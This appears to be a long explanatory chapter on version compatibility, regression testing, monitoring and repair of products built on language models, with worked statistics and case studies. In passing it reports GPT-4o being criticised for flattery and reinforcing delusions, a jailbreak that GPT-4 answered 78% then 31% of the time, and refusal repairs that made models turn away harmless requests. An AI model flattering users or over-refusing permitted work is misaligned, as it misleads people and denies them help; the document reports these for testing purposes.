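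The convention needs a declared interface, because a compatible release is one that still works for every program that relies only on that interface. Providers do declare the format of their messages, and some give each version a number. Version 2026-10-21 of Anthropic's API, for example, now returns an error for any request that includes the temperature setting. Google has also deprecated the setting. A shop that relied on a temperature of zero has to give up greedy decoding when it moves to Anthropic's version, but its developers will find out from the first failed request.

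Model providers don't declare whether an update's behaviour is compatible with the previous version's. Names like GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 look like version numbers but follow no rule about compatibility. Without a specification, nobody can say which changes in the answers would count as breaking. The same update can also help one product and harm another. For example, longer explanations may please customers in a chat product but overflow a database field in another.

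A notice reproduced in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* illustrates the difference between the two kinds of compatibility. From 15 December 2026, nine weeks after releasing Gemini 4 Argon, Google will send requests for that model to Gemini 4 Carbon. Google says that "existing integrations keep working" because the two models share a message format. But it also warns that Carbon may use more tokens on complex tasks, which would raise costs and slow responses, and tells developers to check their time limits.

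A provider can promise compatibility when the promise is precise enough to check. When Google replaced a preview of its embedding model in November 2026, it stated that the new version used the same embedding space, so customers could keep their stored vectors. A shop could have checked this by embedding its returns policy with both versions and comparing the results. The shop has no similar way to check that a new language model will answer every question about returns as well as the old one did.

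Updates to ordinary libraries also sometimes break programs, even when the declared interface stays the same, but a library's maker can say whether the old behaviour was guaranteed. Researchers have methods for training a new model to keep more of the old one's correct answers, but none of the three providers commits to using them in its retirement policy.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back after some paying users complained. OpenAI (2026) said these users had wanted more time to switch models for tasks such as generating creative ideas, and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. It used the feedback in designing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Business customers could use it in their customised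 assistants until 3 April, and it remained available through the API for longer.

These users valued a property that appears in no schema and few benchmarks, so a higher score for GPT-5 did not address their complaint. According to VentureBeat, one critic, Terre, argued that GPT-4o was prone to flattery and to reinforcing delusions, and that the campaign to save it was itself evidence of the problem. If Terre was right, the change was partly a bug fix even though it broke something users relied on, and semantic versioning has no number for a release that does both.

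### Early evidence of changed behaviour

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the best-known result, GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number is prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable.

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of the paper's first version, pointed out that every number in the test was prime. When the critics tested the snapshots on 500 composite numbers, the March snapshot almost always answered "prime" and the June snapshot almost always answered "composite", so the apparent loss of ability was mostly a change in the default answer.

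Chen and colleagues' revised version uses a balanced test of 500 primes and 500 composites, on which accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The two results probably differ because the critics left out composites with factors below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random. More than half of the composites in their range are even and therefore easy to recognise. The June snapshot still answered "composite" almost every time, which scores about 50% on a balanced test. It had also stopped writing out its reasoning, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning in both months, so the update had changed how the model responded to that instruction.

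The critics also objected to the scoring of code. On 50 programming problems, the share of GPT-4's replies that ran as written and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June snapshot put formatting marks around the code. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the share instead rose from 52% to 70% between the two snapshots. The newer model wrote better code, but it would have broken any product that ran the replies directly.

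In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) asked how developers should test for such changes. They used five models from the GPT-3.5 family to label comments as toxic or non-toxic, with four prompts and two sets of comments. Moving from an older model to a newer one lowered accuracy in 58.8% of cases. One update cut the accuracy of the simplest prompt from 76.7% to 67.1%, but raised the accuracy of a prompt with two worked examples from 73.3% to 77.4%. The best prompt for one model version may therefore not be the best for the next.

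On average, 10.9% of predictions went from right to wrong in an update. In ordinary regression testing, one such failure signals a bug, but almost no model update would pass by that standard. Average accuracy over the whole test set is too coarse a measure, since 90% of the regressions among GitHub discussions were on toxic ones, which made up only 42.5% of that set. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend setting a pass mark for each meaningful group of cases, recording the prompt version along with the model version, and allowing for random variation in answers.

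### An upgrade measured question by question

In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) applied these ideas to much newer models. They compared GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 public test items: 500 graduate-level knowledge questions, 100 olympiad mathematics problems and 300 prompts with exact instructions to follow. They sent each item to each model 50 times between 30 July and 13 August 2026, which gave 135,000 replies. Only the model's name changed between requests, as when a developer updates a dependency and leaves the rest of the program alone.

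The 50 runs give an estimate of the pass probability, the chance that a model answers an item correctly. Suppose the older model is right in 40 runs and the newer one in 25. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least that large if the 100 results were divided between the models at random. Here that probability is about 0.3%, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

With hundreds of items, some will look different by luck. Xu and Wu controlled for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the *m* probabilities from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which

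*p*₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05 × *k*/*m*

The *k* items with the smallest probabilities then count as significant, and on average no more than 5% of them should be false alarms. Xu and Wu also required the pass probability to change by at least 20 percentage points. As a check, they shuffled the models' labels 1,000 times and repeated the analysis, which flagged no items as changed.

| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
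|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | Instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

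In every row, some items improved and others got worse. Even with the largest rise in the average, 7.3 points, 6.0% of items got worse. Among the rows where the average rose, the highest share of items that got worse was 8.3% (25 of the 300 instruction prompts), with a rise of 1.9 points. In the direct move from GPT-5.4 to Sol, 10.7% of the instruction prompts improved, although the average fell by 2.0 points.

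The true number of changes is probably higher. A fall from 45 correct answers out of 50 to 35 is exactly 20 points, but Fisher's test gives it a p-value of about 0.02, which would not be low enough after correcting for testing many items. Lowering the threshold from 20 points to 10 barely changed the shares, because 50 runs are too few to confirm small changes.

Running each item once would have been much less informative. Xu and Wu randomly picked one reply per item from each model and counted how often a right answer became wrong. This happened for only 87 of the 202 reliable regressions and in 88 cases with no reliable regression, so half of these apparent failures would have misled a developer.

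The change from GPT-5.5 to Sol also affected costs. On the instruction prompts, the median number of tokens per request rose by 13%, but the 95th percentile rose by 68%. A budget based on the median request would not have covered most of the increase.

### When the format causes the regression

Xu and Wu scored the instruction prompts in two ways. Strict scoring checks the model's reply as written. Loose scoring applies the same checks after removing some formatting differences.

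| Model | Strict score | Loose score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 62.8% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.6% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.7% | 69.7% |

Moving from GPT-5.5 to Sol lowered the score by 3.9 points under strict scoring but only 0.04 points under loose scoring. Sol followed the instructions about as well on average but more often got the exact format wrong, much as GPT-4's June 2023 snapshot had with its code.

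A person reading the replies might not notice the difference, but for a program that has to extract a value from the text, a reply it can't parse is as useless as a wrong one. About one more reply in 26 would fail this way on prompts like these. Developers should therefore score test replies with the parser the product uses. They may avoid much of the loss by making the parser more tolerant, or by using constrained decoding where a schema can express the required format. Xu and Wu's item-by-item results use strict scoring, so the loose average could still hide gains and losses on individual prompts.

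### How far public test items represent real products

Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models were neither always right nor always wrong. They rejected several popular ones, including GPQA Diamond, because too few of their items met this condition. This makes changes easier to measure, but it means the shares in the table don't apply to an ordinary product. If the shop's assistant already answers most questions about returns correctly every time, an update may affect far fewer of those answers.

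A product could also do worse than the table suggests. Its developers have probably tuned its prompts to the old model, and its requests may contain retrieved passages, tool results and a long conversation, whereas the test items were single requests with no harness. Public items may also have appeared in the models' training data, while the shop's policy probably did not. Xu and Wu cite a test by the company Toloka on 711 business workflows, which also found regressions on individual tasks between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Toloka's test is closer to real use, but it had only five runs per task.

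Xu and Wu collected all the replies from one model before starting on the next, so a temporary serving fault like Anthropic's in 2025 could have looked like a difference between models. Shuffling the labels would not reveal this. The results are strong evidence that a higher average can hide regressions, but a developer can't use 8.3% as a forecast for a particular product.

### Detecting an unannounced change

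The simplest precaution is to record the model identifier returned with each reply and raise an alert if it changes. This won't detect a change to the model behind an alias if the identifier stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

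A developer can catch such changes by asking the model the same questions at regular intervals. *ChatLog* (2023) did this with ChatGPT, using questions from 21 benchmarks in monthly and daily tests. Suppose the shop asks its assistant 100 questions a day and normally gets 90 right answers. If the answers vary independently, the daily count has a standard deviation of at most three, so a day with 80 right answers is worth investigating. A lasting fall to 87 would be hard to tell from normal variation on any one day, but it would show in the average over about ten days.

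The developer also needs to know how much a model's answers vary when the model hasn't been updated. When Chen and colleagues put opinion questions to the same version of GPT-3.5 twice, 2.8% of the answers changed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the two versions, 27% changed, far more than this variation would explain.

Some tests need no right answers. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, had models write reviews, news stories and tweets, then measured features such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary. For each feature, they compared two collections of text with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. If *F*₁(*x*) and *F*₂(*x*) are the shares of texts in each collection that score at most *x*, the test uses the largest gap between them:

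*D* = max |*F*₁(*x*) − *F*₂(*x*)|

A large *D* suggests that different models wrote the two collections. Checking more features makes a large gap more likely to appear by chance, so each test needs a stricter significance level. With 20 features, for example, a 5% level becomes 0.25% for each one. Dima and colleagues found that simple features could distinguish the models they tested, some of which differed greatly in size. A small update to one model may be harder to detect.

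The near-tie method from Chauvin and colleagues may work poorly on models that no longer accept a temperature setting, because it relies on a very low temperature. Neither method can tell whether a change matters to a product. A change of style may be harmless to the shop, while a new error about one clause of the returns policy would barely affect the style. The developer still has to rerun the product's own tests after an alarm.

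### What pinning a version protects

Pinning a version means requesting a specific snapshot instead of an alias. The provider then cannot move the product to a new model just by updating the alias, and the developer has time to compare the two versions before switching.

The protection ends when the snapshot is retired. In the *Clarification needed* thread, a developer asked whether they could safely switch from a dated snapshot of GPT-5 mini to the undated name when the snapshot shut down. OpenAI's list gives both names the same shutdown date, so switching would not avoid the shutdown. Fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's models shut down with the model they are based on.

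Pinning fixes the choice of model for as long as the snapshot is available, but it doesn't fix everything that affects the answers. The faults at Anthropic in 2025 changed the replies of models whose names stayed the same. Pinning also doesn't stop customers from asking new kinds of questions or the shop from changing its returns policy.

Staying on an old version also has drawbacks. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 a set of sensitive questions with a well-known jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. The March 2023 version directly answered 78% of the questions, and the June version answered 31%. A developer who pinned the March version to keep its code format would also have kept its greater vulnerability to this jailbreak.

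In some cases, a developer can pay OpenAI for dedicated capacity to keep using a version after its shutdown date. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models, but customers can't send requests to those models, so this doesn't keep a product running. A developer using an open-weight model can keep a copy of the weights along with the exact serving software and settings. No provider can then retire the model or reroute its requests, but the developer has to pay for the computers and find and fix any faults.

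## Testing and releasing a product that contains a model

A developer who moves a product to a new model or edits its prompt has to check whether the product still works. A unit test, which compares the output for a fixed input with an expected output, works badly for the shop's assistant because the assistant's answers vary and many wordings are acceptable.

Developers can instead check a property of the reply, such as whether it correctly says that the customer can return the kettle, and run the test many times. They can then require, for example, that at least 95% of replies have the property. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) lets such tests pass, fail or be inconclusive. If 96 of 100 replies have the property, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 90% to 98%, so the shop can't yet tell whether the assistant meets the threshold.

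The threshold should depend on how people use the product. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that an agent with a 75% success rate succeeds three times in a row only 42% of the time, which matters to customers who expect it to work every time. The guide suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures. That is enough to detect large changes early in development, but detecting small changes takes far more runs.

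### How many runs a test needs

Suppose the shop wants to be 95% confident that its assistant reveals another customer's address in fewer than 1% of conversations. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of *n* test conversations without a failure would be 0.99ⁿ. This first drops below 5% at *n* = 299, so the shop needs 299 test conversations without a failure. If one fails, it needs 473 in total with no second failure.

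The rule also blocks many acceptable releases. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.5% meets the requirement but has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure.

Comparing two versions takes more runs, because both success rates are uncertain. If the rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, with an average of *p̄*, the number of runs per version is

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

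The constant 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real fall (the test's power) at 80%.

| Fall in the success rate | Runs needed per version |
|---|---|
| 95% to 85% | 141 |
| 95% to 90% | 435 |
| 95% to 92% | 1,059 |
| 95% to 93% | 2,213 |

Testing each of 50 cases separately for a fall from 95% to 90% takes 50 × 435 × 2 = 43,500 runs, which cost $435 at one cent each. Bhardwaj puts a complex agent run at $5 to $15, and at those prices the same test would cost $217,500 to $652,500. His own estimate for a 50-case suite is lower, at $25,000 to $75,000, because he uses only 100 runs per case and looks for a fall of ten points. The 7,605 runs in his experiments cost $227, or about three cents each, so the high prices apply only to long and expensive tasks.

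If each of the 50 cases has a 5% risk of a false alarm, an unchanged product would trigger at least one alarm in 92% of releases. The shop should therefore use a stricter significance level for each case or combine related cases.

Sequential testing needs fewer runs because it stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose the old version is known to be right 95% of the time, and the shop wants to detect a fall to 90%. It keeps a running ratio that starts at 1. Each right answer multiplies the ratio by 0.90/0.95, and each wrong answer multiplies it by 0.10/0.05, or 2. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing a real fall, the new version fails when the ratio reaches 16 and passes when it drops below about 0.21. A version that gets its first 29 answers right passes with no further runs. In Bhardwaj's experiments, sequential testing cut the number of runs by 78%.

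Repeating a few questions is less informative than asking many different ones. Asking 15 questions 29 times each also makes 435 runs, but it reveals little about how the product will handle the other questions customers ask. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example with questions of evenly spread difficulty, where asking each question twice reduces the variance of the average score by a third and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

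Miller also recommends giving both versions the same questions and analysing the difference in their scores on each one, since some questions are hard for both. He calculates that detecting a 3-point difference this way takes 969 questions, ignoring run-to-run variation. That figure uses a variance of 1/9 for the difference, but his assumptions give 1/12, which lowers the number of questions to about 727.

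### Tests that need no right answer

Someone normally has to supply the right answer for each new test question. Metamorphic testing, which dates from 1998, avoids this by checking how the answer changes when the question changes. A developer may not know whether a particular customer can return a kettle, but knows that replacing "cracked" with "broken" should leave the answer the same. An earlier delivery date should never turn a "no" into a "yes". With each of these rules, called metamorphic relations, the developer can turn thousands of old customer questions into tests.

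In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) applied 36 metamorphic relations to three models in about 560,000 tests. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) reports that the models violated the relations in 18% of tests on average, and in up to 80% for some relations. When the researchers checked 937 violations by hand, only about 62% were real faults. In the others, the rewording had changed the meaning, or both answers were acceptable. If that sample is typical, the models failed in about 11% of tests.

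The three models, which include GPT-4 and Llama 3, are now old. In *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged changes to code about as well after the researchers altered the code without changing its behaviour as it did before. This result covers only one narrow task, and the model may have seen similar examples in training.

Because answers vary, a single pair of replies is weak evidence. If the assistant is right 95% of the time with either wording, two replies will disagree 9.5% of the time. The shop should run each wording repeatedly and compare the rates. It also needs some tests with known answers, since an assistant that wrongly refuses both the "cracked" and the "broken" kettle passes the metamorphic test.

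### Grading by code, people and models

Ordinary code can grade some results, for instance by checking whether a refund appears in the order database. Anthropic's guide recommends using code where practical, and checking the final result rather than each step, because agents often find valid routes the designer didn't expect. Code can also grade incorrectly. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after Anthropic corrected the test and used a less restrictive harness.

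A person or another model has to judge whether a reply clearly explains the returns policy. People are slow and expensive, though most of the teams Pan and colleagues surveyed relied on them. A model is cheaper, but it makes mistakes of its own.

In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model grader agreed with people on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because both marked most answers correct. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance,

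κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

People marked 72.0% of the answers correct, and the model marked 62.1% of them correct. Marking at random at those rates would produce 55.3% agreement, so kappa is (0.883 − 0.553)/(1 − 0.553), or about 0.74. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Most of the grading model's errors were correct answers marked wrong, often because they lacked detail. Such strict grading makes a regression harder to detect. At the same error rates, an assistant that is right 95% of the time would score about 81%, and one that is right 90% of the time would score about 77%. Telling the two apart would take about 1,560 runs per version, compared with 435 if the grader made no errors.

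*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the largest recent comparison, covering 21 models and about 541,000 judgements. Each model chose the better of two answers. When one answer was objectively correct, kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. On a test of human preferences, the best model agreed with people 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51.

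Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, but chance agreement can explain only part of it. With three equally likely verdicts (first answer, second answer or tie), 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77. The agreement figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them, so the models probably had trouble recognising ties.

Norman and colleagues also found that a grader can be consistent but biased. Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts each time they repeated the test, but it favored one position enough to move the first answer's share of wins 19 percentage points away from 50%. Showing each pair of answers in both orders exposes this bias. The researchers switched off extended reasoning in the models that had it, so graders that reason first might do better.

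How closely models agree with experts when grading depends heavily on the task. *SecRespond* (2026) gave graders a detailed marking scheme for responses to cyberattacks, and models and a security expert reached a weighted kappa of 0.94, a measure of agreement that here penalises near misses only lightly. In *InsightPro* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's scores for research ideas had a correlation of only 0.59 with experts' scores, but the correlation among the experts was no higher, at 0.57.

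A grader can also work on one kind of text and fail on another. In *BenGER* (2026), a small test on German law, GPT-5.4-mini was good enough to replace a human reviewer when grading answers written by people, but not when grading answers written by models. The shop should therefore have staff mark a sample of the assistant's replies and compare their marks with the grader's.

### A release step by step

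Chishti and colleagues arrange such tests into a process for deciding whether to adopt a new model. The shop could follow it like this:

1. Write down the permitted behaviour, with a threshold for each rule. For example, at least 95% of answers about returns must match the policy, every record must follow the schema, and no reply may reveal another customer's data.

2. Group the tests by risk, so that better answers about delivery can't hide worse ones about refunds. Run each test several times and record the model, the prompt version and the date.

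3. Compare each group's results with its threshold. This is the gate, and it blocks the update if any group falls short.

4. After a failure, change the prompt or the workflow, or switch to a fallback, and run the tests again.

A threshold of 100% means little unless the contract also sets the number of runs. If 99.9% of runs produce a valid record, a test of 500 runs has a 39% chance of at least one failure. A test of 20 runs will nearly always pass, but a pass shows only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 14%.

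Chishti and colleagues call their trial exploratory. They ran 25 prompts by hand on seven Claude models through the public website, three to five times each, and chose their thresholds by intuition. Requests for structured output produced the most regressions, while code for databases and logins stayed mostly stable. One function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day, but the version it wrote the next day failed one. They suspected an unannounced change in the service, but ordinary variation is just as plausible with so few runs. Even five clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of 45%. The trial suggests the process is workable, but it didn't measure how often a gate would stop a harmful update or block a safe one.

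A gate that fails on any bad result would block most releases. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* recommends tracking the overall pass rate over time, so that expected variation doesn't halt development. This works for minor matters such as tone, but an average can hide regressions on individual questions, so the shop still needs separate gates for refunds and privacy.

After an update passes the gate, a staged rollout limits the harm from anything the tests missed. Suppose the assistant handles 1,000 conversations a day, and the update lowers its success rate from 95% to 90%. If every customer gets the new version at once, the update will cause about 50 extra wrong answers a day. If only 5% get it, the update will cause two or three, but the shop will need about nine days to collect 435 conversations with the new version.

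Live conversations don't come with correct answers to check against, so the shop has to monitor indirect signs such as complaints, transfers to staff and reversed refunds, and have people read a sample of conversations. If the results get worse, the shop can roll back to the old prompt, settings and model. To be able to do this, it has to keep all three together and finish the rollout well before the provider retires the old model. A rollback won't recover refunds the assistant has already paid.

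### Three changes to Claude Code

Between 4 March and 20 April 2026, some users of the programming tool Claude Code complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's postmortem of 23 April, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traced the complaints to three changes in the harness and its settings. The changes also affected Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. The API worked normally throughout, so products that called it with their own harness were unaffected. But a product built on the SDK could have been affected even though the model had not changed.

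On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium because long thinking had made the tool appear frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much less delay on most tasks, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind the worse results. Most users kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible in the tool, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.

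The next change contained an ordinary bug. When a user returned after more than an hour, the tool was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once to save time. From 26 March, it deleted the reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it became forgetful and repeated itself.

This bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, tests of the whole system and use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April. The intended behaviour was precise, so an ordinary test that resumed an idle session and sent several messages might have caught it. When Anthropic later gave its review tool all the relevant repositories,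 the tool found the bug with Opus 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6.

On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt to make Opus 4.7 less wordy. The line limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. It had passed several weeks of internal tests. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

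A drop in one test out of many can be due to chance, though a similar drop in both models makes that less likely. Removing one line also took little effort. The earlier tests could easily have missed a loss of this size. Even on a suite that contained the right kind of task, reliably detecting a fall from 95% to 92% would take about 1,059 runs per version.

The three changes affected different users at different times, so they looked like a general decline. Anthropic started investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* also reports an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. The files recorded what the tool did, which is easier to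 compare over time than users' opinions.

Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. Changes meant for one model will apply only to that model. More staff will use the public version of the tool, and the review tool will have access to code from more repositories. Any change that might make the model less capable will also go through a broader set of tests, a waiting period and a gradual rollout.

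The broader tests address the fault in the prompt most directly. Staff using the public version would have been more likely to encounter the bug that affected idle sessions. No test could have shown whether users would accept weaker answers in exchange for speed, but a gradual rollout could have shown their reaction before everyone got the new default.

### Why results often lead to no repair

Anthropic could undo each change once it had found it, but many teams know that their product is performing badly without knowing what to change. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people who build or evaluate products that use language models, 17 of whom had trouble turning test results into improvements.

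Some test results are too vague to act on. One team tested a chatbot with a young Black woman, who found it patronising. The team accepted her criticism but couldn't tell whether to change the tone, the length of the replies or the instructions about the chatbot's character. Numerical scores can be just as hard to act on. One participant asked what the team would do if their product scored 0.5 for "groundedness", meaning how well its answers match the source documents. The developers had no plan beyond watching for trends, and nobody would say whether a bad score would lead them to withdraw the product.

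Even a precise score may not show which part is faulty. If the shop's assistant gives wrong answers about returns, the cause could be the prompt, the model, the retrieval settings or a combination. One participant said that when tests found such problems late in development, the team released the product anyway and put off fixing the faults.

van der Maden and colleagues suggest deciding in advance how each part is likely to fail, how the team would detect it and what it could then adjust. They also recommend keeping a log of observations and changing one thing at a time. These suggestions come from the participants' experience and from earlier research, and nobody has yet tested whether they close the gap. The interviews took place between February and May 2025, and many participants came through professional networks, so the 17 out of 19 can't show how common the problem is across the industry.

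Anthropic found the harmful line in its prompt by changing one thing at a time, but this can be expensive. To detect a five-point difference between the current assistant and each of six possible changes, the shop would need seven sets of 435 runs, or 3,045 in total. Testing changes separately could also miss a fault that takes two changes to fix. For example, better retrieval may not help until the prompt tells the model to use the retrieved policy. Correcting one part's output by hand, as Nushi and colleagues did, is a cheaper way to start.

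## What a model is made from and how it is repaired

When a fault is in the model rather than the harness, engineers have to repair weights that nobody wrote by hand. In *Foundation Model Engineering*, Ran, Yang and colleagues (2024) propose that engineers manage a model's ingredients the way they manage source code.

### Training data as source code

Programmers write source code in a language that people can read, and a compiler translates it into a binary, the file that the computer runs. By analogy, a model's training data and network design are the source code, training is the compilation, and the weights are the binary.

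Ran and colleagues predict a foundation model (FM) crisis within a decade, which they call the "FM crisis" after the software crisis of the late 1960s. Models and datasets were growing exponentially. By their count, OpenAI updated its models every two weeks on average, while the core of the Linux operating system gets a new version every nine or ten weeks. Customers wanted many variants, and Hugging Face, a public hub for sharing models, already held 254,871 models of one common design. Data scientists, model developers and subject experts had to work together but used different vocabularies. This evidence shows a growing workload but doesn't measure failed projects or wasted money.

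The main proposals in this area have advanced unevenly. One is declarative data management, in which a developer describes what clean or correctly labelled data should look like and the system writes the functions that clean or label it. Tools for parts of this existed before 2024, such as Snorkel, which combines many rough labelling rules into one estimate of the correct label. A coding agent can now write a cleaning function from a plain description, but somebody still has to check what the function removes.

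Developers can also put a model's weights under version control. Git-Theta, from 2023, extends the version-control program Git to track changes to a model's parameters. Hugging Face keeps models in Git repositories, so a developer can request an exact revision. But comparing two sets of weights shows millions of changed numbers that a reader can't interpret, unlike the lines of code that differ between two versions of a program.

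Merging combines several fine-tuned copies of a model into one. A simple method subtracts the base model's weights from each copy's, scales the differences, and adds them to the base. This often works when the copies share a base. Git stops and reports a conflict when two programmers have changed the same line, but adding weights always produces a usable file, even when the copies learned incompatible things, so only testing can reveal the conflict. Ran and colleagues also want corrections to a base model to reach its fine-tuned copies automatically, but this is still mostly an aspiration.

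### Why repairs spread

A programmer can often fix a fault by changing one line and recompiling. Retraining a large model from scratch costs far too much to do for each fault, so engineers make most updates by training the existing weights further. This is like patching a compiled binary, which programmers usually avoid.

In 2015, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google explained in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* why changes to a learned model are hard to contain. Suppose a model predicts sales from price, season and advertising. If the pattern of prices changes and engineers retrain the model, its weights for season and advertising may change too, because training fits all the weights together. Sculley and colleagues called this entanglement and summed it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They applied it to training settings and the choice of data as well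 as to inputs. The phrase exaggerates, since many effects are too small to matter, but engineers can't reliably tell in advance which ones will matter.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless case. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched, and rose again with GPT-5.4. Replies in an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per reply as the rest. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, a training reward meant to encourage that personality had favoured replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

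The reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion in other training samples. Developers also use some of a model's replies as later training data, which can reinforce such a habit. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 was in training by then, so the company added an instruction against mentioning goblins to the prompt of Codex, its programming tool.

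### Four kinds of repair

| Repair | What it changes | Reach | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt instruction | The text sent with each request | Every request that includes it, if the model complies | Changes in other behaviour |
| Output filter | Nothing in the model | Only faults that the filter recognises | Blocked harmless replies |
| Fine-tuning | Many weights, or a small added set | Cases like the training examples, and often others | Lost skills and new habits |
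| Direct editing | A few weight matrices | Often a single fact | Damage that builds up over many edits |

An instruction is quick to add and remove, but the instructions in a prompt also interact. Anthropic says its April 2026 limit on wordiness caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so testing that line in a different prompt might not have revealed the harm.

Instructions can also be too weak. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, found that "Generate safe responses" barely reduced toxic text from several open-weight models. They instead trained a patch of 50 vectors, which the software places before the user's text, where the model would normally receive words. Training adjusts only the vectors, first to imitate a safer model's replies and then to favour those replies over the original model's. For a version of Llama 2 with about 6.7 billion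 weights, the patch has 50 × 4,096 = 204,800 numbers, or 0.003% as many. It reduced toxicity substantially and brought gender bias close to the safer model's level. A provider could distribute such a small file between releases, but a customer of a hosted model usually couldn't install it, because an ordinary API accepts text, not vectors.

Arif and colleagues looked for side effects mainly with broad measures, such as fluency. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) show in *PatchBench* that these can miss damage to how a model handles requests similar to the ones being repaired. They tested four methods that make a model refuse harmful requests by adjusting its internal activity as it runs. For each request that a model had wrongly answered, they generated 19 variants with the same harmful intent and ten harmless requests with similar wording or structure. Some repairs made models refuse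 many of the harmless requests while hardly changing their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A shop that stops its assistant from explaining how to cheat the returns desk should therefore also check that it still answers honest questions about proof of purchase.

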